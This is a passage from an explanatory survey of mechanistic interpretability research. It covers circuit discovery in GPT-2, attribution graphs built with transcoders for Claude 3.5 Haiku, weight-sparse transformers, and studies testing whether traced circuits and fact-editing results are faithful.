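
The team supported each label with further experiments. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a name. For name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

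They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads. One carries the repeated name itself and the other carries the position where it first appeared. By patching in sentences that reversed one or both signals, they found that the difference between the two names' scores is roughly:

difference = 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than the name signal. Reversing both makes the model prefer "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

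### Checking the name circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation on the sentences with unrelated names. The model kept 87% of the original score difference.

This test is not demanding enough, because a smaller circuit passed it despite missing parts that the model could use. Without the backup and negative heads, the smaller circuit's score difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But when the team removed some of the smaller circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, the full model often performed much better. The backup heads are among the missing parts. Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned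 to compensate in this way because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

The 26-head circuit did better in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit is still incomplete, although every head in it contributes at least a little.

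The circuit also suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause more errors. The extra "Mary" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit, however, that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

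The circuit explains why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The replacement activations came from sentences that also end with a name, so they preserve whatever makes the model predict one. The team did not explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, or what the MLP layers do. The model can still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first is removed, but not when all of them are.

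### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph of heads and MLP layers joined by connections:

1. Start with every connection in place, at the output.
2. Take a connection into the current component and replace its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names.
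3. Measure how far the predicted probabilities now differ from the full model's. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently.
4. Repeat for every other connection into that component, then move to earlier components.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the hand-found circuit. The name circuit is much larger, with 1,041 connections when each head's queries, keys and values are counted separately.

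ACDC's results depend heavily on the settings. For the name circuit, its AUC was 0.87 when it replaced signals with those from corrupted prompts, but only 0.54, close to guessing, when it replaced them with zeros. On two tiny models with a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted prompts. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell which setting to trust. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, since removing a part that counts against the right answer does little harm. The hand-found circuits used to judge ACDC may also contain errors.

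ACDC finds connections but doesn't show what they do. A single attention head or MLP layer also has many unrelated functions, so a label that fits one set of prompts may not fit another.

### Transcoders

Researchers at Anthropic wanted smaller parts with clearer meanings. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, unlike the sparse autoencoders that Gorton trained on InceptionV1. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at once.

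Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the list of numbers entering the MLP in layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output y(ℓ) by adding up the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones:

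ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k)

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty on active features:

λ · Σ over features i of tanh(c · ‖W_dec(i)‖ · a(i))

Because the tanh function levels off at 1, making a strong feature stronger adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly limits how many features are active.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. An average of 235 were active for each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active and 11.5%.

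Features that span layers shorten the paths. For a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which each "Copenhagen" feature activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but can also make it wrong. The ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version hides.

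### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were only prompts that the original model completed correctly, and with a confidence below 80% to exclude easy cases. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% in its own version of the experiment.

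A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original, so Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections for each prompt. They add an "error node" at every layer and token, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze how much each position attends to every other, and the factors that rescale the activations, at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

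Once the attention is fixed, every step between two features is a plain weighted sum. The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely next token. The strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

strength(s → t) = a(s) · Σ over ℓ of W_dec(s → ℓ) · J(ℓ → t) · W_enc(t)

The sum covers the layers from s's layer to the one before t's. W_dec(s → ℓ) is what the source adds at layer ℓ, W_enc(t) is what the target responds to, and J(ℓ → t) adds up all the routes between them, through attention heads or straight through the running sum.

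In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 4 and adds 1 unit per unit of activation. An attention head passes this on with an attention of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, and the target multiplies it by 2. The strength of the connection is 4 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. If the attention were 0.1, the strength would be 0.64. The graph uses the attention value but doesn't show how the model computed it.

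The strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input, just as 6 from x1 and −1 from x2 add up to h1's sum of 5 in the cat-and-dog network.

### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output over every path. They take the absolute value of each strength and divide it so that the connections into each node add up to 1. If the matrix M holds the results, M² covers all paths of two steps, M³ all paths of three steps, and so on. The total has a short formula:

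M + M² + M³ + ... = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The formula adds up all the paths without listing them. In the cat-and-dog network, the contributions of 10 from h1 and −5 from h3 become shares of 2/3 and 1/3 when their signs are ignored. The inputs x1 and x2 supply 6/7 and 1/7 of h1, and 3/5 and 2/5 of h3. The influence of x1 is therefore 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 3/5, or about 77%, and x2 has the other 23%. As with Garson's algorithm, these percentages don't show that x2 counted against "cat", although the connections in the finished graph keep their signs.

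By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and then removes the weaker connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. What remains still takes time to read, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", for example several features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

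The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original model, usually to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Rankings of many feature pairs by influence in the graph and by measured effect agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were good one layer later but much worse many layers later.

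### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then found its capital, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

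The graph shows a main route to "Austin" and a shortcut. On the main route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both the "Texas" features and the features that promote a capital then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score for "Austin". The shortcut leads to the answer without passing through "Texas".

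The researchers fixed the labels and groups before running their tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They then suppressed one group at a time:

| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall; "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall; "Texas" hardly changes | |
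| "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |

(The table leaves out results that the researchers describe only in a diagram.)

The most convincing test replaced the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not have produced California's capital. Substituting other places also worked, although the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, especially for places that were not US states. The test shows that the model can use the state as an intermediate step and that this step affects the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes in the unaltered model.

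### Addition, rhymes and a diagnosis

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph splits into two routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, so this interpretation isn't exact.

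The model needs a feature for "6 plus 9" because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature's input is one number that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If its threshold is zero and it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so it can't respond only to sums of 5.

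When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. Nothing in the graph matches that description. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model has to add a volume number to a founding year. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed a predicted publication year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is right, because the citation looks nothing like an addition problem.

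In another example, the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features at the line break for a new final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

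The medical example describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Its "preeclampsia" features were active, although the prompt doesn't contain that word, and their strongest inputs came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder problems, a diagnosis it had also represented. This was a textbook case, but for a man with symptoms of heart failure, the graph didn't show whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

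### When attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are from that quarter, and even they show only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is a major cause of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Path patching can find this missing step, and the team studying GPT-2 used it to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

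Ameisen and colleagues describe other failures. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and it names Michael Jordan's sport partly because other features switch those features off.

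The features may also be too specific. Twelve prompts led the model to output "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve. Researchers can group such features by hand, but that adds their judgement to the graph.

### Models trained to have few connections

The alternative is to train a model that is easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that write Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

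They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. To find it, they put gates on the model's parts, like the gates on VGG-16's channels, except that each gate was fully open or closed and a closed gate output the part's average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

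The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
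3. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that the model could mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so with a threshold of 0.1 (an invented figure), the longer list would be treated as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability.

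A short trace predicted an error on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it. This kind of evidence would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott, who doubt that short explanations can capture rare cases. But the task and the model are both very simple. The bracket circuit is also less isolated than the one for strings, since its six main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

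For a model of a given total size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method can't produce an interpretable version of a leading model. They also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as Lillicrap and Kording had suggested.

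They are more hopeful about studying ordinary models indirectly. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

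*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

### Open tools and the work of 2026

Anyone can now make attribution graphs for models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode jointly replicated and extended the method, and the results are on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. Circuit-Tracer, an open-source library from Michael Hanna and colleagues, builds the graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used it to study planning, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used it to trace how a concept becomes readable from a model's activations. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen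 and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. OpenAI has also released the weights and circuits of its sparse models.

Much of the later work tries to explain attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why one position attends to another by finding pairs of features, one at each position, that raise the attention between them, and adds this information to the graphs. In the "Aunt Sally" example, such a pair could link "Aunt" at the end of the text to a feature for "the word before was Aunt". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into interpretable parts.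 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents HeadVis, an open-source tool for examining what a head attends to and writes across many kinds of text.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention disappears. Explaining 90% of a connection between two features then required, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. As with OpenAI's sparse models, the new model is simpler to trace, but tracing it does not explain the original.

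*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features automatically. It tests this method against 15 reference graphs for a single model. The method does not use information about where in the text each feature is active or how the features influence one another, though people use both when they read a graph.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends tracing with transcoders to models that take both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to models that generate images. *DifFRACT* tried to correct the colour that a model gives an object by default, and changing features chosen from the graph worked better than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. But on one of the models, changing the features from the graph destroyed a third of the objects.

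Transcoders have improved only slightly on the usual scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. It scored best of four designs on 100 prompts, but only slightly better than a version with a fixed number per layer. The share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error node was 0.04 higher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether the learned features are needed. Replacement models built from a limited number of the original neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, and many transcoder features turned out to be "neurons in disguise".

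## From 2022: tests of whether a traced path is the real one

A trace can look convincing and still be wrong. It may point to a part of the network that matters less than it seems, or be one of many routes that would pass the same test. Its score may depend on how the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the same method may give an equally neat result for a network that has learned nothing. Since 2022, researchers have tested for each of these errors, mostly in language models. Many tests use the task that the name circuit in GPT-2 small performs, which is completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

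### Where a model keeps a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, keeps facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and record every activation.
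2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

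They tested this by editing a single MLP layer with a method they call ROME. It treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the activations for "Space Needle") into a value v (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the weights to

Ŵ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − W·k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k)

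Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the change to other memories small. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work, although earlier edits had seemed to confirm the traces. The paper compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts traced to layer 6, but the correlation between tracing results and editing success at that layer was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing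 results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. However, they found much the same with three other editing methods, a second model and a second set of facts. They also made the editing task more like tracing. The link was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

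Causal tracing measures where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing measures where a change can override that information. The researchers therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer already stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed correction to those heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of correction at random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible correction for each set of heads. 16 random heads now often worked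 as well as the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as retraining the model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough on their own. The earlier comparison had been misleading because its correction suited the chosen heads better.

Results from 2026 suggest that even the traced location is unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt expressed it. These are a few examples, not a systematic count. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated strongly with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33). Comparing layers is an easier test than comparing individual facts, and tracing passed it in only one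 model.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

A network can contain several circuits that each reproduce its answers. The following network, invented for illustration, has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if its output is above ¼:

- n1 = ReLU(A − B)
- n2 = ReLU(B − A)
- n3 = ReLU(A + B)
- n4 = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- output = ½·n1 + ½·n2 + ½·n3 − n4

The network computes XOR, so its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If we remove hidden neurons n3 and n4, the output is ½ or 0 and every answer is still right. The remaining circuit checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". If we remove n1 and n2 instead, every answer is also right, but the remaining circuit checks for "A or B, but not both". The two circuits share no hidden neurons and use different logic.

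Labels can be ambiguous too. The activation of n3 is 0, 1 or 2, so we can label it "A or B" if we count it as active above 0, or "A and B" if we count it as active above 1. With all four neurons in the circuit, both labels are consistent with the output.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit the same small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, for 45,543 explanations in all. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to swapped activations exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

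The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. But some of the explanations do contradict each other, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest one did not resolve the disagreement. Having several explanations should concern anyone who wants to know how a network reached an answer, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. In the example above, testing each circuit alone can't decide between them,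 but adding up contributions can, because it shows that each pair of neurons supplies half of the output.

### Different circuits for the same sentences

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that complete the sentences about John and Mary when every other connection is set to zero, and penalized reusing connections from an earlier circuit. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Twenty such circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, of which 11 appeared in all of them.

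By intersecting circuits, Chen and colleagues found a core of 11 shared connections that chose the right name more than 90% of the time on its own. A subset of three chose the right name 86.7% of the time. These three lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a single attention head, and from that head to the output.

That head is one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit, which lower the score of the name they attend to. In the intact model, they usually attend to the correct name. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no signal about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of every name. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves the task in a way the full model does not, and, as with the perverse pruning of VGG-16, its correct answer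 does not show how the full model reaches that answer.

Chen and colleagues argue that the competing circuits are all active during normal use, but their results suggest that the variety comes partly from the test. When they ran ACDC, the automated search, with the attention heads in different orders and replaced the removed signals with zeros, the resulting circuits shared 4% of their connections. When they used signals from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, the circuits shared 29%. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% if a circuit only had to choose the right name, but 34% if it had to match all of the model's probabilities. More demanding tests therefore rule out many of the alternatives, but not all.

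Circuits that look different may also be doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of repeating an earlier sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and could distinguish the rules using the tests.

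Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons small enough to try every subset. In one test, the model Qwen3-1.7B was given a question whose answer is "Scar", which it could reach only by first working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the model answered "Simba" to the harder question. Trying all 4,096 subsets of the 12 showed that copying just four neurons was enough to produce that answer.

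Yavuz repeated this with other questions and two more models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was more common when the model was unsure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of the other 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

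### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit can't run by itself until a researcher decides what the missing parts should output. The usual score compares how far the right answer is ahead of the wrong one in the circuit and in the full model:

faithfulness = 100% × (score difference in the circuit) / (score difference in the full model)

The cat-and-dog network shows how much the replacement can matter. For the input (3, 1), "cat" is ahead by 5. Suppose the proposed circuit is h1 alone, and we replace h2 and h3 with zeros, with their values for the input (3, 4), or with the average of their values for the two inputs:

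| Replacement | h2, h3 | Cat score | Dog score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0, 0 | 10 | −5 | 300% |
| Average | 0.5, 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Values for (3, 4) | 1, 11 | 2 | 7 | −100% |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists this as one of six choices behind every such test. The other five are how finely to divide the model; whether to replace components, connections or whole paths; which tokens to include; whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies it reviews each made a different combination of choices. The original study of the name circuit described particular connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing whole heads.

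When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for published circuits, the scores often changed considerably. They don't recommend a single ablation, because each one tests the circuit on a different task. A score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the ablation used. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, while replacing it with the output from a similar sentence removes only what differs between the two sentences, so the circuit doesn't have to account for the grammar they share.

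Makou and colleagues found that one of these choices alone can hide most of a circuit's failures. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit than when they kept only the connections the search had selected.

In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small model to zero, which reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly changed from one question to the next. The model needs these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. Without the replacement test, a researcher could easily have concluded that they did.

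### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence. On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should no longer be related to the full model's.
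- Minimality. Removing any connection should matter more than removing one that is known to be useless. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Researchers had planted two of these by using a program called Tracr to write a known algorithm into a model's weights. The other four came from trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
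|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Choosing the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a description of Python code | fail | fail | pass |

The planted circuits show that the tests can be passed. The failures mean that the other circuits are incomplete or contain unnecessary parts, not that they are meaningless. Shi and colleagues found that these circuits were far from random, and that removing 20% of the connections in two of them had little effect.

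### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several measurements of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this to some extent. The model had learned nothing about reviews, but a random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn to use it.

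Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the chance correlations in this example, but it doesn't rule out real effects that an untrained network also produces. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that a feature came from training.

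*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps. If a finding is stronger in the trained network than in all B randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 5%. For probes, such a test removed some false findings and made others look much weaker. But it can't show which of two circuits is right if both depend on training. In that case, the paper recommends running more varied experiments and reporting every explanation that still fits.

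Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a different control, the circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition and choosing the right name, in five language models. One of their methods, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, for all components at once. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which many tasks need.

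Circuits of individual neurons gave the opposite result. Removing them harmed their own task far more than other tasks, but the circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. In a typical example's circuit, at most about 5% of the neurons appeared in at least half of the examples. The method also affected which circuit was found more than the task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (1 means identical), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

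### Patching that opens an unused route

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a layer's activations because they think features are directions rather than single neurons. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that this can create an illusion by activating a "dormant" pathway that the model does not normally use.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, r and s. Neuron r is 10 if "John" is the repeated name and 0 if it is "Mary", but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron s strongly affects the output, but is 0 for both names. Neither neuron carries the name to the output, so copying both activations from a "John" run into a "Mary" run changes only r and leaves the output the same.

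Suppose we patch only the direction that points equally along r and s. The two runs differ by (10, 0), and the component of this difference along that direction is (5, 5). The patch therefore sets s to 5, and the output changes as if the layer normally transmitted the name. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily select this one.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending a method that searches for such directions. One of their arguments, according to Méloux and colleagues, is that a direction found this way can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good defence of using the method for control, but not for tracing a decision, because the unpatched model never used that route. In the small example, patching the whole layer exposes the illusion.

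### Mechanisms with known answers

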